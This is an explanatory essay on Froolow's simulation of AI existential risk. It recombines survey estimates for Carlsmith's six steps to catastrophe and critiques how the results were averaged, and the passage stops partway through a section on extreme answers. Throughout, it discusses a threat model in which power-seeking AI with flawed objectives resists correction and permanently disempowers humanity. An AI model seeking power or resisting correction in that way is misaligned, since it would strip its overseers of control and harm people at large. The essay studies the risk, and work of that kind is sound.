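# Froolow's simulation of AI risk and its finding that most simulated worlds are low-risk

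## The question, the six-step model and the survey

In 2022 a health economist who writes online as Froolow took 42 people's estimates of the probability of each of six steps leading to an AI catastrophe and recombined them at random 5,000 times. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, while a few had a very high risk. He summarised the simulated risks in a single figure of 1.6%, whereas multiplying the survey's average answers gives 18.7%. He concluded that uncertainty about the inputs "dissolves" high estimates of the risk.

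In the catastrophe Froolow models, humans lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any job a person can, and it permanently takes power away from nearly everyone. People who worry about this had mostly stated the risk as a single number. Froolow came from health economics, where the models used to judge whether a treatment is worth its price have many inputs that nobody knows exactly. Health economists therefore rerun a model with many plausible inputs and look at how the results vary. This explores parameter uncertainty, which is not knowing the right numbers to put into a model whose form is taken as given. Froolow mostly left structural uncertainty, which is not knowing whether the model has the right form, for a later essay.

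Froolow's essay, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, takes its title and method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. Froolow had already argued in another contest that effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, neglect this kind of analysis. The judges there liked parts of the argument but told him he hadn't shown why it mattered in areas that rely less on measurement, so he used AI risk as a worked example.

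### The contest

Froolow wrote the essay for a contest that the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced in September 2022. The fund wanted outsiders to test the beliefs behind its spending on AI. Nick Beckstead, who then worked at the fund, estimated that if someone develops AGI by 2070, there is a 15% chance that humanity goes extinct, or loses most of its future potential, because it loses control of that AGI. The fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%.

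A figure of 1.6% would have fallen in the top prize band if the fund had accepted it. Froolow seems to use 3% as the cutoff for a "low-risk world" because the fund chose that threshold for its largest prize. He might have used a different cutoff if the contest had set other thresholds.

Beckstead also defined probabilities as fair betting odds, at which he would be about equally happy to bet for or against. He didn't require entrants to share this definition, but it matters for interpreting Froolow's answer because a number that summarizes a group's opinions well may not be fair betting odds.

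The Future Fund never judged the entries as planned. FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, launched a successor contest in March 2023 and accepted work that had first appeared as early as September 2022. The contest received 135 submissions. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists Froolow's essay, under the name Alex Bates, among the winners of a $25,000 third prize.

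The prize shows that some careful readers found the essay useful, but not that they believed the 1.6% figure. Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries and sometimes liked an entry for arguing crisply towards a conclusion they rejected.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Froolow used an existing model of how AI might go wrong rather than building his own. He searched the archives of two discussion sites, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, for anyone who had laid out the steps to catastrophe and put a probability on each. Well-known writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom did not qualify because it gave no probabilities. The eleven models he found all shared one structure, because ten were reviews of the eleventh that changed only its numbers.

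It came from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would do for them. His worry was that a system like this, if its objectives were wrong, would have reason to seek power and to resist correction. He split the path to disaster into six steps, each with a rough probability that assumes all the earlier ones have happened:

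1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%). The other 20% is mostly the chance that collections of narrower tools do the same work.
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, yet still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%). Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and give people a chance to react.
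5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. This counts as an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic and lasting loss of what humanity's future could have been (95%).

Because each number is conditional on the steps before it, multiplying them gives the chance of the whole sequence:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith put the risk at about 5% by 2070. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that skip one of the steps. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, the latest figure in the report. He did not publish new probabilities for the individual steps.

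Carlsmith acknowledged that his estimates were shaky. When he used low-end and high-end guesses for every step, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He had also tried a rough version of Froolow's later method, sampling from ranges of probabilities. He reported that this narrowed the spread a bit but missed some of the correlations between steps.

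Carlsmith also worried that splitting the argument into steps might push the estimate down. People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true, and so treat the later ones as less connected to them than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, in which case every extra step lowers the final estimate. As a partial check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three steps and again got about 5%, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in six steps.

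Froolow had to alter the model to fit the Future Fund's question. He dropped the first step, since the question assumes that AGI arrives. That change alone would raise Carlsmith's original figure from about 5% to about 8%. He also removed the 2070 deadline for the catastrophe itself.

Froolow then brought the count back to six by adding a step that nobody deliberately gives the AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity. The fund was asking about loss of control, and he wanted to separate that from people misusing an AI that does what they tell it. He thought Carlsmith's model combined the two. This looks like a misreading, because Carlsmith counts only power-seeking that comes from problems with a system's objectives, and says in a footnote that he leaves out cases where AI empowers human actors in the wrong ways.

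Froolow also reworded Carlsmith's fourth step. Carlsmith asked whether deployed systems would seek power and cause a trillion dollars of damage, while Froolow asked whether the AGI would be exposed to inputs that give it the power to cause a lot of damage. Froolow's condition is easier to meet, which may explain part of any gap between the two sets of answers.

### The survey

Froolow put his six questions to readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and Astral Codex Ten, a blog with much the same audience. He left out the AI Alignment Forum, where more of the technical researchers post, because he misread his notes. Forty-two people answered, and 14 of them described themselves as experts, either fully or marginally. The respondents were volunteers who already read about AI risk, not a random sample.

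*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* describes several faults in the survey. Froolow forgot to tell respondents how to treat the chance that some other disaster wipes out humanity first. Some allowed for it and some didn't, so he thought the answers were slightly too high on average. Respondents also differed in how they understood his question about "alignment", the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. He asked for single numbers, which frustrated a few people whose real view was something like "either very likely or very unlikely". Although Beckstead's question assumed AGI by 2070, seven respondents expected it later and three expected it in 2070 exactly. Froolow kept their answers because they did not differ significantly from the rest.

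Froolow changed very little in the data. His main adjustment was to turn every answer of 0% into 1% and every answer of 100% into 99%. He needed this because of the kind of average he was going to use, and he justified it on the grounds that people who write 100% mean "almost certain". He left answers of 99.9% alone, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%, which he called slightly inelegant.

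### Three kinds of average

Suppose three people put the chance of an event at 1%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is the sum of these numbers divided by three, which is 20.3%. The median is the middle value, 10%.

Calculating the geometric mean of odds starts with converting each probability to odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. 1% becomes 1/99, 10% becomes 1/9 and 50% becomes 1. The product of the three is 1/891, and its cube root, used because there are three people, is about 0.104. Dividing these odds by one plus themselves turns them back into a probability of 0.104 / 1.104, or about 9.4%.

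Extreme answers affect these averages very differently. If the most optimistic person switches from 1% to 0.1%, the arithmetic mean barely moves, from 20.3% to 20.0%, and the median stays at 10%, but the geometric mean of odds falls by half, to 4.6%. A switch from 99% to 99.9% has the same effect in the opposite direction. Froolow wanted this sensitivity because someone who says 99.99% is claiming to be wrong far less often than someone who says 99%, and the difference hardly changes the arithmetic mean. However, the calculation breaks if anyone answers exactly 0% or 100%, because the odds are then zero or infinite and that one answer determines the average regardless of what everyone else said.

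### What the respondents said

The table gives the average answer for each step from *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Each average is the geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability. Each answer is the probability of that step if AGI exists and the steps above it have happened.

| Step | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
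| Aligned AGI is at first much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI gets inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six steps** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
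| **Overall risk, asked directly** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

The respondents gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith did in 2021 on four of the five steps that roughly match his. The exception is the last step, which he put at 95%. The biggest gap is on alignment, where he said 40% and they said 72.8%. The step that Froolow added, at 62.5%, reduces the product by more than a third. Without it, and with the other answers unchanged, the product would be about 30%.

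The experts' total was higher, which Froolow attributed to selection, because people who find AI very worrying are the ones who become experts on it. He traced almost all of the gap between the two totals to a single question, whether an AGI that starts out with some power could go on to disempower everyone. This slightly overstates that question's effect. Replacing the 57.0% for that step with the experts' 75.9% raises the total from 18.7% to about 25%, which leaves a gap of nearly five points, mostly from the step about deliberate misuse.

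Froolow also asked people for the overall risk directly, rather than step by step. He took the two totals, 18.7% and 23.2%, as close enough to show that the answers were consistent. They are similar, but the direct figure is higher for both groups, by nearly ten points among the experts. A gap in this direction is what we would expect if breaking a forecast into steps makes people underestimate the risk, as Carlsmith feared, but with 42 respondents and vague questions the evidence is weak.

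The 18.7% is also a questionable baseline for what came next, because it depends on averaging the estimates for each step, using the geometric mean of odds, before multiplying the steps together. Since it uses only one average per step, it doesn't reflect how much the 42 people's estimates differed.

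## What the simulation found

To reflect these differences, Froolow stopped averaging the answers to each question and drew them at random instead. He borrowed the procedure from the Fermi paradox paper:

1. Pick one of the 42 respondents at random and take their answer to the first question, about incentives to build AGI.
2. Do the same for each of the other five questions, picking afresh every time, so that the six answers usually come from different people.
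3. Multiply the six answers. The product is the risk of catastrophe in one simulated world.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and look at how the results vary.

If one run draws probabilities of 98%, 70%, 60%, 90%, 50% and 90%, the risk in that simulated world is their product, about 17%. The next run draws six new probabilities and may give a very different result.

With 42 answers to each of the six questions, there are about 5.5 billion possible combinations, and only 42 of them take every answer from the same person. Nearly every simulated world therefore mixes answers from different respondents. Froolow assumes that people's answers to one question are unrelated to their answers to the others.

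### The base case

About 51% of the simulated worlds have a risk below 3%, including about 38% that fall in Froolow's lowest band. Around 5% of worlds have a risk of 50% or more. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 results is 9.65%, and their geometric mean of odds is 1.6%. The median must lie between 1.6% and 3%, because Froolow says in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that it is higher than the geometric mean, and just over half of the worlds are below 3%.

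The 38% figure is open to some doubt. A commenter who quoted Froolow's results put 33.2% of worlds in the lowest band, which he took to cover risks up to 1%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because with 5,000 runs a share this size usually varies by about one percentage point or less between simulations. The two figures may come from different versions of the model. Froolow replied to the comment but did not correct the 33.2%.

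It is safer to say that about half of the simulated worlds are low-risk than that most are, because the figure is only 51%. Froolow's main claim, that we more probably than not live in a low-risk world, therefore depends on a few percentage points. If the lowest band held 33.2% of worlds and the next one still held 13%, only about 46% would be low-risk.

Many of the other worlds have a moderate risk. According to commenters' figures, 13% of worlds have a risk between 3% and 7%, and 7.6% have a risk above 35%. That leaves roughly 30% of worlds with a risk between 7% and 35%.

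Froolow's 1.6% is an approximation. To calculate the figure exactly, he would have had to multiply 5,000 sets of odds, most of them well below one, and take the 5,000th root, which his computer couldn't do. He said the approximation was close enough. A commenter pointed out that he could have averaged the logarithms of the odds instead, which gives the same answer without producing such tiny numbers. Froolow didn't want readers to put too much weight on the 1.6%, because he thought the spread of results mattered more than any single figure.

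The low-risk worlds contribute little to the arithmetic mean of 9.65%. Even if all of them had a risk of 3%, they would account for only about 1.5 percentage points of it, while the few worlds with a risk of 50% or more account for at least 2.5.

### Where the skew comes from

Froolow explains the skew using the answers to one question, whether an AGI with some power would go on to disempower nearly everyone. The most common answer was about 60%. If all six questions had answers like these, we might expect a typical run to draw about 60% six times, which gives a risk of about 5%. This assumes that the higher and lower draws cancel out. Draws close to 60% nearly do, since 50% × 60% × 70% is 21% and 60% × 60% × 60% is 21.6%. Froolow thought every model of AI risk he had found relied on this assumption without stating it.

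The reasoning fails when a draw is very low. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, well below the 5% we expected after six draws. The sixth draw can't raise the product, because even the highest possible draw, 100%, would leave it at 1.3%. A high draw could make up for a low one if the probabilities were added, but here they are multiplied.

A low draw reduces the risk much more than a high draw can raise it. Drawing 10% instead of 60% divides the risk by six, while drawing 100% instead of 60% multiplies it by only about 1.7, so it would take four draws of 100% to offset one draw of 10%.

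A few low answers are also enough to produce many low-risk worlds. By Froolow's count, ten respondents gave at least one answer below 10%, for a total of 19 such answers out of roughly 250 in the survey. Each draw has about an 8% chance of picking one of these, but each world needs six draws, so more than a third of worlds contain at least one. The risk in those worlds is below 10% whatever the other five answers are. A few worlds with several low answers have a risk of around one in a million.

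We can work out the whole spread of risk exactly in a simpler example. Suppose that for each of six steps, 80% of respondents answer 90% and the other 20% answer 10%. The risk in a simulated world then depends only on how many of its six draws are 10%.

| Draws of 10% | Share of worlds | Risk in those worlds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 53.1% |
| One | 39.3% | 5.9% |
| Two | 24.6% | 0.66% |
| Three or more | 9.9% | 0.07% or less |

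Although four out of five answers at every step are high, about three quarters of the worlds have a risk of 5.9% or less. The arithmetic mean is 16.4%, but no world has a risk close to that. About 85% of the mean comes from the 26% of worlds in which every answer drawn was high.

The next table sets this example beside Froolow's base case. The first row uses the method behind the 18.7% figure.

| Method | Worked example | Base case |
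|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 24.1% | 18.7% |
| Arithmetic mean of simulated worlds | 16.4% | 9.65% |
| Median of simulated worlds | 5.9% | Between 1.6% and 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds of simulated worlds | 4.5% | 1.6% |

Froolow could have estimated the 9.65% without a simulation, because when the draws are independent, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the arithmetic means for each step, apart from random noise. After a commenter pointed this out, Froolow multiplied the survey's arithmetic means and got 9.74%. This is about half of 18.7% because very high answers, such as 99.9%, raise the geometric mean of odds much more than the arithmetic mean. Multiplying arithmetic means already accounts for the low draws, but it doesn't show how unevenly the risk is spread across the simulated worlds.

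Froolow gets both 18.7% and 1.6% from the same survey, using the same kind of average, the geometric mean of odds. He gets 18.7% by averaging the answers for each step and then multiplying the steps, and 1.6% by multiplying first and then averaging. When he averages a single step, an answer of 99% exactly offsets an answer of 1%. When he multiplies first, the 99% leaves the product almost unchanged while the 1% divides it by a hundred, so very high answers lose most of their power to offset very low ones.

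### Low-risk and dangerous worlds

Froolow next asked how we could tell which kind of world we live in. He compared the low-risk worlds with those above 35% risk, which he called dangerous, and looked for steps where the sampled answers differed between the two groups.

The answers about incentives to build AGI look much the same in low-risk and dangerous worlds. The difficulty of alignment separates the two groups better, because many low-risk worlds drew a low probability that alignment is hard and almost no dangerous worlds did. Froolow found two other steps more informative still: whether people would deliberately give an AGI a catastrophic task, and whether a misaligned AGI with some power would go on to disempower nearly everyone. He set the first aside because an AGI killing most people on someone's orders would still be a disaster, though not one caused by loss of control.

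Froolow recommended more research on the remaining question, whether humans could contain a misaligned AGI. In the summary of an early draft of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, however, he named easy alignment as the best early sign of a low-risk world, although the results in the same draft favour containment.

Some of this pattern follows from arithmetic. A product of probabilities can't be larger than the smallest of them, so a dangerous world can't contain any answer of 35% or less. The steps that best separate the two groups tend to be the ones where respondents gave many low answers. This makes the comparison a reasonable guide to which disagreements most affect the result. It is much weaker evidence that containment matters most in reality, because it comes from the same 42 people's guesses.

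The comparison also leaves out the worlds with a risk between 3% and 35%, which make up about 40% of the total. Froolow suggested that funders prepare separate strategies for a high-risk and a low-risk world, instead of preparing for a middling risk. The simulation only partly supports this, since so many of its worlds have a middling risk.

For the same reason, ruling out a dangerous world isn't enough to show that we live in a low-risk one. Froolow wrote that if we could contain a misaligned AGI with a probability of about 60% or better, we would very likely be in a "safe" world. But a 60% chance of containment leaves a 40% chance of disempowerment, and if every other step stays at its survey average, the overall risk is about 13%. Lowering it to 3% would require about a 91% chance of containment. Simulated worlds with a 40% chance of disempowerment can still come out below 3%, but they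 need lower probabilities at some of the other steps too.

Froolow admitted that he had presented his results optimistically. He also gave the pessimistic version, which is that if we learned we don't live in a low-risk world, the risk would be much higher than we had expected.

In the base case, the low-risk worlds contribute at most 1.5 points to the arithmetic mean of 9.65%, so the other 49% of worlds must have an average risk of between about 17% and 20%. That is roughly twice the average for all the worlds and slightly above the 15% that Beckstead started from. About one in six of the remaining worlds is dangerous by Froolow's definition.

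## Whether the skew "dissolves" high estimates

Froolow took the word "dissolve" from work on aliens. Astronomers often use the Drake equation to estimate how many detectable civilisations our galaxy contains. It multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the share of habitable planets where life appears, and how long a civilisation stays detectable. People usually put in one best guess for each factor. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argued that this creates the paradox, because it treats each factor as if we knew it exactly. The product then looks like a confident forecast of many civilisations, yet we have detected none.

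"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example. Suppose nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation arising at any one star, and we know only that each lies between 0 and 0.2. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for each, the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would then expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time.

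The real estimates behave similarly. When Sandberg and colleagues drew each Drake factor at random from published guesses, the mean was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, but 30% of the results were below one. They then used their own judgement of the science, which allowed for enormous uncertainty about how easily life starts, and got a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy, even though the mean was still 27 million. When they took into account that nobody has seen aliens, the 52% rose to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on the kind of evidence they used.

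### Froolow's reading

Froolow thought this method would work for AI risk because the model multiplies conditional probabilities, people's guesses differ by orders of magnitude, and one outcome is drastically different from all the others. He admitted that these guesses probably vary less than guesses about aliens do.

Froolow concluded that people who worry about AI systematically overestimate the risk because they assume that high and low guesses cancel out. He put the actual risk at almost ten times lower than most experts think.

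He therefore advised funders to plan separately for a high-risk world and a low-risk world. In a high-risk world we might give up much of AGI's economic benefit to avoid losing control of it. In a low-risk world we could treat AGI as we treat natural pandemics. He described that approach as mostly an honour system, followed by a massive commitment of resources once an outbreak starts. He thought learning which world we live in could save trillions of dollars in unnecessary precautions.

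Froolow didn't think his result showed that AI was safe. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a title he called "slightly incendiary", he imagined a doctor telling him that donating bone marrow to a stranger carried a 1.6% chance of death, and said he would have to think very hard about donating. He expected most work on reducing AI risk to remain worth its cost.

### Why uncertainty doesn't lower the expected risk

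When the steps are independent, uncertainty about the inputs doesn't lower the expected risk, so it doesn't support Froolow's charge of overestimation. His own results already showed this. He got 9.74% from the survey's arithmetic means and 9.65% from the simulation, and he attributed the small gap to missing survey answers.

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, and their arithmetic mean is 25%. If we knew that both probabilities were exactly 50%, the risk would also be 25%. The uncertainty puts three of the four worlds below 10% without changing the overall chance of catastrophe. The geometric mean of odds for the same four products is 12.5%, but it is lower because of the choice of average.

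The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% also comes from the choice of average, and we can split it into two changes:

- **From 18.7% to about 9.7%.** Both figures come from averaging the answers to each step and multiplying the six averages. The first uses the geometric mean of odds for each step and the second uses the arithmetic mean.
- **From about 9.7% to 1.6%.** Both figures summarise the same simulated worlds. The first is their arithmetic mean and the second is their geometric mean of odds.

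The first change roughly halves the risk and the second divides it by six. If Froolow had used arithmetic means throughout, his estimate would have started at about 9.7% and stayed there.

When a commenter asked about the gap, Froolow called his change of method "a tiny bit naughty". He said he had multiplied the step averages because everyone else implicitly did the same, citing Carlsmith as an example. But Carlsmith multiplied his own probabilities, so he had no group of answers to average.

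People may still overestimate the risk for a related reason. Someone who thinks a step is probably 90% likely, but might be only 20% likely, should give an answer below 90%. If respondents gave the value they found most plausible and ignored the other possibilities, their answers would tend to be too high for steps they consider likely and too low for steps they consider unlikely. Froolow came close to this argument when he described the estimates by Carlsmith and Beckstead as their "most likely" probabilities. We can't tell how large the error is from a survey that asked for single numbers.

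### Why the aliens are different

The rule about means applies to the toy galaxy too, so the expected number of civilisations is 100 whether we use best guesses or random draws. But the chance of an empty galaxy changes, because it isn't proportional to the expected number. If we expect N civilisations, the chance of finding none is about e⁻ᴺ, which is 37% when N is 1 and practically zero when N is 100. Raising N from 100 to 10,000 hardly lowers the chance further, since it can't fall below zero. So if N might be close to zero or might be in the thousands, an empty galaxy is far more likely than if we knew that N was 100.

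Froolow's model has no final step like this. Multiplying the six answers already gives the probability of a catastrophe in each simulated world, so the overall probability is the average of these products. Sandberg and colleagues also took an average at the last stage of their toy example, where 21.45% is the arithmetic mean of the chance of an empty galaxy across all their draws. The same average across Froolow's simulated worlds is 9.65%.

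Froolow also borrowed an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, who discussed the Fermi paper in *SSC Journal Club*. In it, God flips a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if tails. The mean is 5 billion, but we shouldn't be puzzled to see none, because the coin may have landed tails. Alexander concluded that "the mean is meaningless" in this case.

One of Froolow's commenters replied that this works for a number of civilisations but not for a probability. If the coin decides whether our risk of extinction is 3% or 33%, our risk is 18% before we see how it landed. Even in Alexander's example, the probability that aliens exist is 50%, which is the arithmetic mean of 100% and 0%.

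"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" also explained an observation, showing that we shouldn't be surprised to see no sign of alien civilizations. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are about the future, so they don't conflict in the same way with anything we have seen.

### Which average to bet on

The same commenter showed that 1.6% can't be the overall probability if we take the simulated worlds at face value. If 7.6% of them have a risk above 35%, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.66%, to the overall probability. Adding the worlds between 3% and 35%, at the lowest risk they could have, raises the minimum to about 5%.

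He told Froolow that he had to accept either that most respondents had given probabilities that were much too high or that the risk was well above 1.6%. Froolow chose the first, saying that the respondents were wrong because they gave single numbers, and pointed again to the way low draws outweigh high ones. That explains the skew, but it doesn't show that the respondents' numbers were too high on average.

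Another commenter, Ross, who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no part in the contest, asked which average someone should bet on. His first example was a coin equally likely to have a 99% or a 1% chance of landing heads. The overall chance of heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9%. The geometric mean for tails is also 9.9%, so the two don't add up to 100%. Linch, another commenter, pointed out that the geometric mean of odds avoids this problem and gives 50%. Froolow had used odds, although he hadn't made this clear in the main text.

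Ross then gave an example that works against odds as well. You flip two coins and win only if both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you think the two are equally likely. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%. You get $80 if you win and lose $20 otherwise, so you should play if your chance of winning is above 20%.

| Average | Chance of winning | Expected result per game |
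|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 25% | Gain of $5 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.0% | Loss of $11 |

Ross gave the second figure as 9.85%, but this is the odds, which convert to a probability of 9.0%. The slip doesn't affect his argument. If many people played this game, each with a freshly chosen second coin, about a quarter would win, and the average gain across all players would be about $5. So someone who trusted the geometric mean of odds would refuse a good bet.

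Ross thought the choice of average decided whether Froolow's essay should change the fund's mind, because Beckstead defined probability in terms of betting. He noted that 9.65% was close to what the fund already believed about the risk by 2100. It would also have been too high to meet the 7% threshold for the smaller prize.

Froolow accepted that the arithmetic mean was better for the coin game. For his own results he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds, and said he wasn't sure there was a principled reason for either choice. He had tried to defend his choice in a footnote about betting odds, but later added that he had no idea what he had meant and asked readers to ignore it. His main reply was that any single average loses information, and he compared using one to a shop ordering trousers with 1.97 legs because that is the average number of legs per person.

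A funder who has to decide now still needs an overall probability. A project that cut the risk by a tenth in every world would lower the chance of catastrophe by almost one percentage point if the overall risk were 9.65%, but by only 0.16 points if it were 1.6%. The lower figure would therefore make the project look about one-sixth as valuable.

### The case for the geometric mean

Froolow had reasons for using the geometric mean of odds. Jaime Sevilla, whose guide to combining forecasts Froolow relied on, recommends it as the default when several people have each given their overall view. In the two large comparisons Sevilla knew of, it outperformed both the arithmetic mean and the median. He also thought it handled extreme forecasts well.

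The main theoretical argument, which *Aggregating forecasts* also raises, relies on a property called external Bayesianity. A method has this property if it gives the same result whether we combine the forecasts before or after everyone updates on new evidence. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, and then both see evidence that triples the odds of the event. The geometric mean of odds gives about 23% in either order. The arithmetic mean of probabilities gives 51% if we combine the forecasts first and 39% if each forecaster updates first.

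Critics have a good answer to this. The evidence was more likely if the event was going to happen, so the forecaster who said 50% gave the evidence a higher probability and now deserves more trust. If we weight each forecaster by the probability they gave the evidence, the arithmetic mean also gives 51% in both orders. The geometric mean of odds passes the test with fixed weights, so it doesn't account for who predicted the evidence better.

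The best method also depends on why the forecasts differ. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, which argues the other side, gives an example in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and we don't know whom to trust. The geometric mean of odds is 3.2% and the arithmetic mean is 5.5%. If the experts have different evidence and each has part of the truth, 3.2% may well be the better forecast. If exactly one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be, the answer is 5.5%.

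Sevilla makes an exception along these lines, recommending the arithmetic mean for combining models whose assumptions can't all be true. Froolow's simulated worlds seem to fall under this exception, because each assigns its own probabilities to the six steps and at most one of these sets can be correct. Also, almost none of the worlds are forecasts that anyone made.

Linch was more sympathetic. He saw Froolow's data as essentially a survey of forecasters, so he understood why Froolow had started with the geometric mean of odds. But he thought Froolow was far too confident in it.

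Even if we accept this average, it doesn't clearly give a low figure. It is 23.2% for the respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk, but about 2.3% for the product of each respondent's six answers. People's direct estimates were evidently often much higher than their own answers implied, and we can't decide which to believe by choosing an average.

### What a simulated world represents

Froolow's advice to funders doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure. Two situations can have the same overall risk and still call for different plans, as he showed with an example in the comments. You buy a house in a neighbourhood where faulty wiring gives each house a 10% chance of fire per year. A builder then tells you that the houses wired by a man called Smith have a 50% chance, while the others have about 1%. You should rewire or sell the house if Smith wired it, but otherwise you need to do almost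 nothing, so the first step is to find out who did the wiring.

For the average to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses. Most owners therefore live in a low-risk house, just as Froolow says we are probably in a low-risk world. But an insurer who doesn't know which houses Smith wired still has to charge for a 10% risk. The geometric mean of odds is about 2%, and an insurer who set premiums by it would soon go bankrupt.

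The house example also includes a discoverable fact that separates the safe houses from the dangerous ones. It is less clear what would separate Froolow's simulated worlds, which differ only in whose answers the computer happened to draw.

A commenter illustrated the problem with two imaginary respondents. One is certain that a coin flip in 2040 will decide whether humanity survives. The other thinks that alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Both put the risk at 50%. The second would find it very valuable to learn how hard alignment is, while the first believes there is nothing to learn. Both would give the same answer in Froolow's survey, so his simulation would produce the same spread whether everyone were like the first respondent or the second.

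The spread therefore measures how much people's answers differ. It may be a rough guide to how much we could learn, since people often disagree about things that research could settle. But 42 people who all shared the second respondent's view would produce no spread, even though they would all be very unsure about alignment.

Ross made a similar point with urns. Suppose you have a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball. You might first be given one of two urns at random, and we can choose the urns in several ways without changing the overall risk:

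| Chance of each urn | Danger in each urn | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 9.9% and 10.1% | 10% |
| 50% and 50% | 19% and 1% | 10% |
| 10% and 90% | 99.1% and 0.1% | 10% |

In the last row, one urn is nearly always deadly and the other is nearly always safe, so the danger depends almost entirely on which urn you get. You could remove almost all of the danger if you can influence which urn that is, but otherwise there may be little you can do.

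Ross thought that Froolow's survey left the same question open. Suppose three quarters of experts are sure that aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI, and the rest are sure that it isn't. They may disagree about a fact of nature that nobody can change. Or the answer may depend on who can build AGI, because large developers can afford teams to work on alignment and small ones often can't. In that case, a funder could lower the risk by helping to prevent developers without such teams from building AGI.

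## What changes when the data or the model change

Froolow reran the simulation several times to show that he hadn't just chosen data that gave him the result he wanted. The results remain skewed in most of these reruns, but low-risk worlds don't remain the majority.

### Other people's estimates

Two of the reruns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* address the same question as the base case. One uses only the 14 respondents who described themselves as experts. The other uses the numbers that Carlsmith and his ten reviewers gave for Carlsmith's original steps. Because Carlsmith and the reviewers had answered a slightly different question, Froolow treated the arrival of AGI as certain and multiplied the odds of every other step by 1.5, which turns 40% into 50%. He admitted that he had no theoretical reason for this adjustment and made it because it brought the overall risk into line with the Future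 Fund's 15%. After the change, Carlsmith's own five remaining numbers multiply to about 15%. This rerun therefore gives some evidence about the spread of risk, but not about its average.

In both reruns, 35% to 40% of the simulated worlds are low-risk, compared with 51% in the base case. Under either set of estimates, we probably don't live in a low-risk world, so Froolow's main claim fails. He was still satisfied, because low-risk worlds remained common and the geometric mean of odds stayed around or below 3%.

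Froolow also ran the simulation on the original numbers from Carlsmith and the reviewers, without the adjustment. Low-risk worlds again far outnumbered high-risk ones. This supports his finding less than it seems to, because those numbers include the chance that nobody builds AGI by 2070, and Carlsmith's own total was already only about 5%. The sample is also very small, and a commenter noticed that two of the three lowest numbers in the reviewers' table came from the same person.

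Another rerun checked whether the method produces a skew even when there is hardly any uncertainty. Froolow made 20 slightly altered copies of each of Carlsmith's six probabilities, none more than 1% away from the original, and sampled from those. The skew vanished, and the results clustered around Carlsmith's 5%. We should expect this, because even if all six numbers rise or fall by a percentage point together, the product stays between 4.6% and 5.7%. The check shows that the skew comes from the disagreement in the data, not from a mistake in the spreadsheet. It doesn't show whether randomly mixing different people's answers is a good way to represent that disagreement.

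### A few very low answers

A commenter asked how much the result depended on extreme answers. He pointed out that when Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, estimated nuclear risk, it dropped the highest and lowest of its seven forecasts for each step. Froolow's respondents were volunteers, and some might have had little practice with probabilities, so the case for dropping extreme answers seemed stronger here.

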